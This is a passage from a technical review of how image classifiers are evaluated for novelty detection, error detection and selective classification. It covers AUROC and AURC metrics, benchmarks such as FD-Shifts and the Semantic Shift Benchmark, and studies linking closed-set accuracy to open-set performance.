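To see how, let $a$ be the closed-set accuracy, the ordinary test accuracy on the known classes. Draw one known and one novel input at random. The known input is correctly labelled with probability $a$, and the score then ranks it above the novel one with probability $A_{cn}$, the AUROC for correct against novel inputs. With probability $1-a$ it is wrongly labelled, and the chance of the right order is $A_{wn}$, the AUROC for wrong against novel inputs. Therefore

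$$\text{novelty AUROC} = a\,A_{cn} + (1-a)\,A_{wn}.$$

This holds for the seven invented pictures from the start. Three of the five known pictures have correct labels, so $a=0.6$. The score puts five of the six correct–novel pairs and two of the four wrong–novel pairs in the right order, which gives $0.6\times 5/6+0.4\times 1/2=0.70$, the same 70% found earlier.

### How errors and accuracy enter the novelty AUROC

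A method can raise its novelty AUROC by ranking errors above novel inputs. Suppose two scores both rank every correct answer above every error and novel input, which makes them perfect for SCOD. The first ranks errors above novel inputs, and the second ranks them below. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, which has an accuracy of 73.3%, the first score's novelty AUROC would be 100% and the second's would be 73.3%. The energy score reached 76.4% on that network, so it would beat the second score on novelty AUROC even though the second is perfect for SCOD.

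Higher accuracy also raises the novelty AUROC. Let $A_{cn}=0.90$ and $A_{wn}=0.60$. With an accuracy of 0.80, the novelty AUROC is $0.72+0.12=0.84$. With an accuracy of 0.90, it is $0.81+0.06=0.87$, although the score separates each group from the novel inputs no better than before. If the two group values stay fixed, the gain is the rise in accuracy times $A_{cn}-A_{wn}$. A new classifier usually changes those values too, but a paper that proposes a new training method and reports a 3-point gain in novelty AUROC should still report the accuracy, since better classification alone could explain the gain.

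The false-positive rate at 95% true positives depends on the same thing. Suppose a classifier mislabels 200 of 1,000 known images, and a score ranks all 200 below the other 800. To accept 950 known images, the detector must accept all 800 correctly labeled images and 150 of the mislabeled ones. This requires a low threshold, which also lets many novel inputs through.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and eight sets of novel images. They compared MSP with the maximum logit, the energy score, ViM and GradNorm (a score based on the network's gradients). When they set the threshold to keep 95% of the correctly labelled images instead of 95% of all known images, every method let through fewer novel images, as expected with a stricter threshold. But MSP improved the most and reached about the same level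 as the others. Much of its deficit in the usual comparison therefore came from known images that the classifier had mislabelled. MSP ranked these images low, which is correct if the user wants errors rejected.

### A benchmark across several kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues make three objections to existing benchmarks. One is that different research fields use different metrics, some of which exclude competing methods. For example, log loss can evaluate softmax probabilities but not distances or maximum logits. Misclassification AUROC can evaluate any score but, as the RegMixup results showed, doesn't account for the classifier's accuracy.

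They also object that the tests cover too few causes of failure. Researchers have mostly tested error detection on images from the training distribution and novelty detection on images from new classes. In use, a classifier also has to handle known classes under new conditions, such as in photographs from a different camera. Their third objection is that most papers on novelty detection state the aim of catching a classifier's failures, but measure whether a detector recognises the dataset an image came from.

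Their own benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wildlife photographs (iWildCam), microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON-17) and groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS). Depending on the dataset, the test images are

- ordinary test images
- images of known classes from new subgroups or new places
- corrupted images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths
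- images from new classes, either similar in style to the training images or from a very different source.

The study trained small convolutional networks and compared 12 scores on them. It also compared nine scores on a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. The scores included MSP, entropy, the maximum logit and, for the transformer only, the Mahalanobis distance. Several others used Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the results of repeated runs (here 50) with random units switched off. Three came from methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence.

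No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The following AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, are for transformers trained on CIFAR-100. In the subgroup test, the network learned broad groups of classes, with one class from each group left out of training.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
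| Missing members of known groups | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

MSP is clearly best in the first three rows, where a correct label is still possible. The other two scores have an advantage only in the tests with new classes, and neither is best in both. The numbers in the last row are large mainly because the test contained about 26,000 house numbers and 8,200 correctly classified known images. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 420. Values can be compared within a row, but not between rows.

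Jaeger and colleagues remove known images that the classifier gets wrong from the tests with new classes. They argue that a benchmark for new classes should not penalise a score for rejecting these images or let them distract from the new classes. In the identity, this keeps the comparison behind $A_{cn}$ and drops the one behind $A_{wn}$. Accuracy still affects the AURC, because removing more errors leaves fewer known images among the novel ones. But unlike SCOD, the tests never present known-class errors and new classes together.

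The paper concludes that novelty methods lead on inputs far from the training data and lose this lead when new classes resemble the known ones, with one exception. Its transformer results fit this conclusion less well. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first among the nine scores when the new classes were similar digits, and when a classifier trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was given the other dataset as new classes. But it ranked last on new animal classes in wildlife photographs, with an AURC of 360 against 267 for MSP. The evidence supports the broader claim that a lead on new classes does not carry over to other causes of failure, but it does not show that novelty methods help only when the new inputs look very different.

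The "softmax baseline" is also more than one method. On tissue images from a new hospital, the transformer had an AURC of 62.5 with ordinary MSP and 304 with the version averaged over dropout. On ordinary tissue images, the convolutional network's MSP scored 10.1, while two of the three specially trained confidence methods did better, at 5.0 and 4.1. The result is strong evidence about performance across many tests, but a user with one application could still find a better score than MSP.

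FD-Shifts also shows why a benchmark for rejection should take accuracy into account. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. On CIFAR-100 it detected errors better than MSP averaged over dropout, with an AUROC of 88.9% against 87.5%. But dropout also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%. This outweighed ConfidNet's advantage in detecting errors, so MSP with dropout had the better (lower) AURC, 67.0 against 72.7.

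### Rounding can reverse a comparison with MSP

Jaeger and colleagues found that many published MSP baselines may be too low because of rounding. When one logit is far above the rest, the largest softmax output rounds to exactly 1. With two classes and the usual 32-bit numbers, this happens once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17. Gaps of 20 and 30 then both give an MSP of 1, so the score can't be used to rank those inputs by the network's confidence. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap has to reach about 37.

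The loss is largest for accurate classifiers, which tend to be very confident. The table shows MSP's results on CIFAR-10 for the vision transformer, which labels 98.8% of the images correctly.

| Precision | Outputs affected by rounding | Misclassification AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 69.30% | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 85.85% | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 94.90% | 0.95 |

The classifier and its predicted labels are the same in every row. The maximum logit avoids this problem because it does not pass through the softmax, and its AUROC on the same task was 92.8%. A researcher using 32-bit arithmetic would conclude that the maximum logit detects errors better than MSP by 7 AUROC points, but in 64-bit arithmetic MSP leads by 2 points. The convolutional networks were much less sensitive to precision, and their AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 93.73% in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

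Rounding can also distort novelty detection, since it creates ties between known and novel inputs at the top of the ranking. Researchers can easily prevent this by converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax, or by dividing them by a constant to shrink the gaps between them. Converting the softmax outputs afterwards does not help, because rounding has already removed the differences. A comparison that shows MSP performing worse on a highly accurate transformer is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how the softmax was computed.

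### Confident errors dominate AURC

FD-Shifts ranks methods by AURC, and a later paper from the same research group criticises that choice. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in position $k$ of $n$ increases the risk at every coverage from $k/n$ upwards. At each of these points, its contribution is divided by the number of accepted inputs, so the error adds

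$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

to the AURC. With 1,000 test inputs, the most confident error possible adds 0.0075, while an error in the middle of the ranking adds 0.0007, about eleven times less.

This weighting can make a worse system look better. Consider three systems that each classify ten inputs:

| System | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Misclassification AUROC | AURC |
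|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 0.303 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 0.149 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 0.259 |

A and B have equal accuracy and AUROC, but A's AURC is twice as high because it ranks one of its errors first. System C makes more errors than A and ranks them less well, yet has a better AURC.

Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It replaces the error rate among accepted inputs with accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which is how Chow measured errors in 1970. In large samples,

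$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where AUROC is the one for correct against wrong answers. Lower values are better. The second term is the part that remains even with a perfect ranking, and improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the total. In the example, the formula gives 0.100 for A and B and 0.165 for C, so the system with more errors and a worse ranking now comes last. The most confident error possible counts about twice as much as one in the middle, not eleven times as much.

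The flaw also affects real comparisons. Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10. One used Deep Gamblers, which trains a network to hold back part of its confidence, and the other used the entropy of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but dropout had the better AURC because a few of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors were very confident. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled in the dataset, so a few labelling mistakes can decide which method has the better AURC.

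When Traub and colleagues recalculated the FD-Shifts results with AUGRC, the three best scores out of 13 changed on five of the six datasets. These rankings are for ordinary test images, and Traub and colleagues do not claim that the changes make novelty scores superior. But the changes mean that small differences in AURC are weak evidence about which of two scores is better. The error rate among accepted inputs, which AURC averages, is still the right quantity for a user who has fixed a threshold and wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer.

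### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

The experiments in FD-Shifts used imperfect detectors, so they left open whether a better novelty detector would also stop the classifier's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector, which is easy when the source of each image is known. The simulated detector rejected every image from the novel set and accepted every image from the ordinary test set. They then counted how many of the classifier's errors the detector had rejected.

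The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as known data and paired each with nine other sets of images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brighter, blurred or pixelated versions of the known images, and three contained images deliberately altered to fool the network. Testing each pair on two networks gave 54 tests. Even in the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It caught a smaller share in the other tests, where it also rejected many correct answers.

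Part of this result is arithmetic. For new classes, every answer to a novel input is wrong, and the detector misses exactly the errors on known inputs. If a share $\pi$ of test inputs is known, it catches

$$\frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi)+\pi(1-a)}$$

of all errors. With an accuracy of 95% and equal numbers of known and novel inputs, this is 95%. If only 1% of inputs are novel, it is 17%, with the same classifier and the same perfect detector. The figure of 93% therefore reflects the mixture that Guérin and colleagues chose, and in many applications the share would be much lower.

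Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors under both definitions, using statistical tests across all 54 cases. Which detectors did better depended on the definition. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its internal representation falls inside boxes drawn around the training data, caught the largest share of the classifier's errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching novel inputs. They improved it slightly by drawing the boxes only around training images that the network had classified correctly. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejected inputs that were errors stayed at about 68%.

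### Rejecting whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a detector should target the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. One reason is that the line between familiar and novel is arbitrary for images that still belong to a known class. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and finally 38%. There is no obvious brightness at which a photograph of a dog becomes novel, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network still classifies it correctly.

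Averly and Chao define the inputs to reject in the same way and call the task model-specific, so the correct decision for an image can differ between classifiers. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, their ResNet-50 classifies 36% of the images correctly. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, classifies 61% correctly. The second network should therefore accept many images that the first should reject.

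This definition includes several older ones as special cases. Some researchers want to accept every image of a known class, however unusual its style, which would be right if the classifier never failed on such images, while others want to reject every image in a new style, which would be right if it always failed. In a test of rejecting every new-style image, with a threshold that kept 95% of ordinary images, MSP wrongly accepted 72% of the ImageNet-R images with the standard network and 92% with CLIP. CLIP looks worse largely because it classifies more of the images correctly.

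Averly and Chao compared how well the five scores detect a classifier's errors. MSP was the best on ordinary ImageNet images with every classifier they used, and generally the best on images in a new style. No score was consistently best on images from new classes. These results agree with the experiments on CIFAR and video and extend them to CLIP models.

Their measure for images in a new style, the F1 score, rises with accuracy even when a system makes no attempt to detect errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted images that are classified correctly and the share of correctly classified images that are accepted. They report that more accurate classifiers have higher F1 scores and infer that generalising better also helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. But a system that accepts every image has an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is now its accuracy on these images. On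 ImageNet-R, that is 0.53 for the standard network and 0.75 for CLIP. Some of the reported trend must come from this effect, just as some gains in novelty AUROC come from accuracy.

### Scoring both tasks in one test

Li and colleagues tested their pairs of scores on OpenOOD, a standard collection of novelty tests. Besides the joint F1 score, they propose a version of AURC for two scores. Coverage is the share of known inputs that pass both thresholds, and accepted novel inputs again count as errors. Many pairs of thresholds give about the same coverage, so they divide coverage into narrow bins and use the lowest risk in each bin.

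Like the joint F1 score, this metric uses thresholds chosen on the test data. It also averages the error rate among accepted inputs over coverage, so the criticism by Traub and colleagues applies to it. A few novel images with very high scores could dominate the result.

Any joint test also has to fix the proportion of novel inputs. If $w$ is the share of errors among all inputs that the classifier should reject, and $A_{cw}$ is the misclassification AUROC, then

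$$\text{joint AUROC} = w\,A_{cw} + (1-w)\,A_{cn}.$$

If a classifier has 80% accuracy on familiar inputs and half the test inputs are novel, errors make up one sixth of the inputs to reject, so the joint figure mostly measures novelty detection. If a tenth are novel, errors make up almost two thirds, and the figure mostly measures error detection. Different scores can therefore do best on two joint benchmarks without either benchmark being wrong. A benchmark that reports results at several proportions of novel inputs, as Narasimhan and colleagues did for CIFAR-100, is more useful than one that reports a single total.

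### When a correct label is not enough

The case for judging detectors by errors depends on the user caring only about whether the label is right. Jaeger and colleagues accept that this is not always true. In anomaly detection, for example, the task is to find unusual inputs, and there may be no classes to predict and therefore no classifier whose errors could serve as the standard.

The same objection can apply when a classifier is present. Suppose an ecologist uses one to sort photographs into broad groups of animals, and a photograph shows a species never recorded in the area. "Deer" may be the right label, but the ecologist still wants to see the picture. Similarly, if the images from a camera on an inspection line are slowly becoming overexposed, the labels may still be mostly right, but the operator wants a warning before that changes. In the brightness experiment, a detector that flagged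 every image at the first level of brightening would be perfect for this operator. It would score very poorly at detecting errors, because the network labels about 80% of those images correctly.

A classifier can also be right by luck. If a two-class classifier guesses on badly corrupted images, about half its answers will be right. An error-based test counts these lucky guesses as answers to keep, although the user has no more reason to trust them than the wrong ones. Chow's rule would reject the right and wrong guesses alike, because it uses the probability of an error rather than the outcome. Over many images, this luck limits the AUROC of every score, so it need not favour any particular method, but it makes correctness a noisy guide to which individual answers deserve trust.

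For an input from a class absent in training, every label the classifier can give is wrong, so both definitions require rejection. They disagree only about known inputs that the classifier mislabels and unusual inputs that it labels correctly. If the purpose is to prevent wrong answers, as it is in most of the novelty papers that Jaeger and colleagues discuss, according to those papers, the classifier's errors are the appropriate standard. The ecologist and the operator need a test of novelty itself, so the usual known-against-novel AUROC suits them, including its requirement to accept ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

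## Studies linking ordinary accuracy to open-set performance

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?*, found that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy were usually also better at separating known classes from novel ones. An ecologist who wants to see every unfamiliar species may therefore not need a method designed to detect novelty. The opposite result would not have been surprising, since a network that fits its known classes very closely might learn little that helps it recognise anything else.

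### Correlations on small datasets and on ImageNet

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network on the standard open-set benchmarks, which divide the classes of existing image collections into known and novel ones.

| Benchmark | Known classes | Novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 | 6 | the other 4 |
| CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 or 50 from CIFAR-100 |
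| TinyImageNet | 20 | the other 180 |

The study compared three methods on five random choices of known classes. The first was ordinary training with MSP as the score. The second was ARPL (adversarial reciprocal point learning), which learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class. An input far from such a point probably belongs to a known class. The third, ARPL+CS, also generates artificial "confusing samples" to stand in for novel classes. Across all methods and datasets, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and novelty AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

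They then took networks of several designs that other researchers had trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 novel classes, one easy and one hard. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Within one family of designs, the ResNets, it was 0.99 and 1.00. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, it was 0.97.

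The correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools datasets of very different difficulty. On handwritten digits, almost any method classifies well and also detects novel digits well, while on TinyImageNet both tasks are hard. These differences between datasets can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose we test three methods on three datasets. Method A has 65% accuracy and 65% AUROC on the first dataset, 80% for both on the second, and 95% for both on the third. On every dataset, method B has 2 points more accuracy and 1 point less AUROC than A, and method C has 2 points less accuracy and 1 point more AUROC. Within each dataset, higher accuracy then always goes with worse novelty detection, but the correlation over all nine results is 0.98.

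The variation between the five choices of known classes is another reason for caution. On TinyImageNet, the MSP baseline's standard deviation across these choices was 4.8 points for accuracy but 1.4 points for AUROC. The slope of a line fitted to these results can't exceed the ratio of the two deviations, so an extra point of accuracy from an easier choice of classes went with at most 0.3 points of AUROC.

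The ResNet results are better evidence because they avoid the pooling problem: all the networks have the same known classes and are tested on the same novel ones. However, the networks differ in size as well as accuracy, and a larger network might be better at both tasks for separate reasons.

The comparison across designs has a different problem. The developers of two networks, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, had pretrained them on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the supposedly novel classes. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge that this helped the transformer, which did not follow the general trend on either set. These two results are therefore weak evidence of how a network responds to classes it has never seen.

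### Better training of a single network

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Vaze and colleagues, who kept the network the same and improved its training. They used accuracy on held-out images of known classes to choose the settings for data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing, so no novel images influenced the choice. The table shows the results of the main steps on TinyImageNet, in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

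| Training | Score | Accuracy | Novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random cropping | MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| The same network | maximum logit | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | maximum logit | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger augmentation added | maximum logit | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, gradual start to training | maximum logit | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing added | maximum logit | 84.2 | 83.0 |
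| Five networks combined | maximum logit | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Across all the steps they tried, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93. The full recipe for a single network gave an AUROC of 82.7% with MSP, and switching to the maximum logit added only 0.3 points. Previous papers had reported 57.7% for the MSP baseline, so the total improvement with MSP was 25 points.

However, about 11 of the 25 points of improvement came from correcting a poorly trained baseline, before any of the steps in the table. Vaze and colleagues traced the 57.7% figure to an earlier study whose published code trained the networks for only 30 epochs. Their own simplest network, trained for 100 epochs with none of the newer techniques, reached 68.9%.

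From the second row to the sixth, accuracy rose by 19.9 points and AUROC by 13.4, or about 0.7 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. This is more than twice the largest slope possible across the five choices of known classes, so a point of accuracy from better training comes with a much larger AUROC gain than a point from easier classes. Part of the AUROC gain follows from the AUROC identity, since a more accurate classifier leaves fewer mislabelled known images to confuse with novel ones.

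The individual steps show that higher accuracy is not the only cause of the higher AUROC. Doubling the training time and changing the schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6, so it must also have helped in some other way. It helped only on TinyImageNet, and the best setting on the other five benchmarks was no label smoothing. It is also a risk for users who want to catch errors as well, because Zhu and colleagues found that it made a classifier's mistakes harder to detect.

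### The improved baseline against specialised methods

Vaze and colleagues gave ARPL+CS the same kind of improved training, including longer schedules and stronger augmentation. This comparison matters for their question because a new method can look better than the baseline only because its inventors trained it more carefully. The values are novelty AUROC in per cent.

| Benchmark | MSP, earlier training | MSP, improved | Maximum logit, improved | ARPL+CS, earlier training | ARPL+CS, improved |
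|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| House numbers | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | 79.0 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |

The improved baseline with the maximum logit and the improved ARPL+CS differ by only 0.03 points on average. The baseline is simpler and trained faster on TinyImageNet, taking about 2.5 hours compared with about 7.5 for ARPL+CS.

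The choice of score matters more here than it did on TinyImageNet. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the average by 1.7 points and the CIFAR-10 result by 3.5. Both scores come from the same classifier, so the gain cannot come from higher accuracy. With MSP, the well-trained classifier would still be slightly behind ARPL+CS.

The comparison is less conclusive for other methods. OSRCI trains a classifier on generated images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them. Improved training raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 87.2%, but it reached only 62.6% on TinyImageNet, so better training does not make all methods equal. OpenHybrid, which estimates the density of known inputs, had a published AUROC of 95.0% on CIFAR-10, still above the improved baseline. It did much worse when Vaze and colleagues trained it themselves, probably because the original researchers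 had trained it for about ten times as many epochs, with ten times as many images per step.

### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark chooses novel classes

On the older benchmarks, a classifier might learn aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, then have to reject bees and babies. A detector could succeed by using differences in colour or background, without identifying the object as a member of a new class. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts novel classes by how closely they are related to the known ones. Its four parts are ImageNet, bird species, car models and aircraft variants.

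For ImageNet, the known classes are the standard 1,000, and the candidates for novel classes are roughly 10,000 others from ImageNet-21K. All of them belong to a tree of categories, in which an elephant is a mammal, a mammal is a vertebrate, and so on. The distance between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other. If "husky" and "beagle" are both directly below "dog", for example, they are two steps apart. The benchmark adds up each candidate's distances to all 1,000 known classes and sorts the candidates by the total. One thousand classes with small totals form the hard split, and 1,000 with large totals form the easy split. (The hard split is the SSB-hard set in Franc and colleagues' experiments.)

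Summing a novel class's distances to all known classes measures difficulty only roughly, because a class that closely resembles one known class can still have a large total if it is far from the other 999. The bird split avoids this by comparing each novel species with its most similar known species. People had labelled the bird photographs for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the benchmark describes each species by how often each attribute appears in its photographs. The hardest novel species are those with the closest match among the known ones. Vaze and colleagues tried a million random choices of known species and kept the one that made the novel species most difficult.

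The other two orderings are based on names and labels. A hard aircraft class is a different variant in the same family as a known class, a medium one shares only its manufacturer with a known class, and an easy one comes from a manufacturer absent in training. The closest car classes differ from a known car only in model year. Vaze and colleagues merge the medium and hard classes when they report results.

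Networks that classify birds, cars and aircraft usually start from ImageNet training, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a network trained on unlabelled photographs of places. The results below compare the maximum logit with ARPL rather than ARPL+CS, which took too much compute to train at this scale.

| Known classes | Easy: maximum logit | Easy: ARPL | Hard: maximum logit | Hard: ARPL |
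|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 74.0 |

The ordinary classifier is clearly ahead on birds and aircraft. It is slightly behind on ImageNet, although its accuracy there is slightly higher than ARPL's (78.8% against 78.2%). But an AUROC of 72.8% does not solve the task, because a novel image still scores above a known one in more than a quarter of random pairs. When Vaze and colleagues conclude that they cannot reject the claim in their title, they mean that the more elaborate methods they tested were not clearly better than a good classifier.

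The kind of novel class affected AUROC much more than the number of novel classes did. Raising the number of randomly chosen novel ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while moving from the easy split to the hard one lowered it by 5 to 6.

A strong classifier's advantage also depends on whether the inputs show new classes of object. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and scored inputs by its maximum logit. The AUROC was 77.7% for CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly above the published 75.7% for outlier exposure. For random noise, which should be easier to tell from photographs, it was only 73.5%, compared with 95.7% for outlier exposure.

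In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) constructed more extreme cases with two artificial datasets of points in a plane. Each has two known classes that a linear classifier separates with 100% accuracy. In the first dataset, the novel points lie far from the boundary between the classes, like the inputs near 6 in the example with two normal classes, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. In the second, the novel points lie close to the boundary, and MSP has an AUROC of 100%. The distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 100% on the first dataset but 32.5% on the second, where a few unusual known points lie near the novel ones. A user therefore cannot predict from accuracy alone how well either score will detect novel inputs.

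### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and novelty detection across 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet data. The training methods differed and included ordinary training, many kinds of data augmentation, self-supervised learning and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. None of the networks was trained on the larger ImageNet collection, so this comparison avoids the pretraining problem in the earlier one.

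Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detection methods to each network, all of which work on a network after training. The eight sets of novel images included the hard ImageNet split, photographs of species, handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate camera faults. For methods with adjustable settings, the researchers chose new settings for each network instead of keeping those developed for ordinary ResNets. They chose them using some novel images, which a user might not have.

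Novelty AUROC rose with accuracy up to about the ordinary network's accuracy (76.2%) and fell beyond it. The rank correlation, which compares orderings instead of fitting a straight line, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Over the whole range it was 0.04, which on its own would suggest no relationship.

The value of −0.08 understates the fall because it comes from individual combinations of network, method and novel data, so differences between methods and datasets hide much of the effect of accuracy. The fall is clearer in the published averages for each network. Among the 26 networks more accurate than the ordinary one, the linear correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is about −0.6.

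Most of the low-accuracy networks had undergone adversarial training, so the rise in novelty detection with accuracy in this range mainly shows that stronger adversarial training harms both. It does not show that raising low accuracy by other means would improve novelty detection.

The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for some of the networks, averaged over all methods and novel datasets. The first two networks come from the same adversarial procedure, but the second was trained on unaltered images, so its training was in effect ordinary.

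| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average novelty AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongly altered images | 54.6 | 71 |
| Same procedure, images unaltered | 75.9 | 89 |
| AugMix (combines distorted copies of one image) | 77.6 | 90 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.6 | 84 |
| Recipe A3 from the timm software library | 77.5 | 79 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 80 |
| Recipe A2 from the same library | 79.9 | 87 |
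| TorchVision 2 (combines several techniques) | 80.9 | 74 |

AugMix, MixUp and recipe A3 reach almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by up to 11 points. Recipe A2 is more accurate than all three and still detects novelty better than two of them. In this range, the training recipe therefore matters more for novelty detection than the accuracy it produces. The finding that novelty detection gets worse as accuracy rises only describes the effect of the most popular recipes for raising accuracy.

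The decline is largest for recipes that combine images or use several strong forms of regularisation, which is meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the network's weights. Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes compress the network's internal representations and bring the maximum logits of known and novel images closer together. They did not vary the components of TorchVision 2 one at a time within the combination, so the experiment doesn't show how much label smoothing contributed. Adding label smoothing had helped in the TinyImageNet experiment.

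### Which detection methods lose most

Methods that depend on the size of the network's activations lost the most performance with the newer recipes. The figures below show the percentage of photographs of novel species that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, so lower is better.

| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31 | 17 |
| MixUp | 58 | 40 |
| CutMix | 71 | 59 |
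| TorchVision 2 | 78 | 89 |

ReAct caps strong activations and depends on novel images producing them in a particular pattern. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, it performs much better than the maximum logit, but with TorchVision 2 training it performs worse. A comparison of the two methods on one ResNet-50 therefore may not hold for another.

Other methods changed less. In the lower accuracy range, AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for MSP but only slightly for the nearest-neighbour distance. In the upper range, AUROC fell negligibly for GRAM, which compares relationships between features at several layers of the network, and for GEN, another score computed from the softmax outputs. It did not fall at all for a method that compares the softmax output with the typical output for each class. A method can therefore be stable even if it uses only the network's outputs.

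A method can also rank well on average without being stable. SCALE, which rescales the activations, declined sharply with the newer recipes but still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21. GRAM was second with 6.5 and varied less. The kind of novel data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC across the results, the particular combination of network and method for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the method alone for 7%. Testing several methods on a network that has already been chosen is therefore more useful than relying on an average ranking.

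Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting novel inputs. Four networks are a small sample, but the result suggests that the earlier transformer's good performance may have depended on its exposure to the supposedly novel classes.

The two main studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Vaze and colleagues obtained their largest gains by training a small, undertrained network properly, and noted that the link between accuracy and novelty detection looked weaker at very high accuracies. Krumpl and colleagues started from a properly trained network and found that further gains in accuracy often came with worse novelty detection. It is therefore reasonable to train a classifier well before adding a specialised detector, but not to choose between two well-trained classifiers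 by accuracy alone.

### Other large-scale tests

Krumpl and colleagues describe several other studies with differing results. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found a positive correlation across many pretrained networks with MSP as the score. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) also found one when they varied the number of wrong labels in the training data. But Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom had worked on the original open-set paper, reported a negative correlation in a large-scale study. According to Krumpl and colleagues, that study used a narrow set of networks trained with outlier exposure and did not show the rise at lower accuracies.

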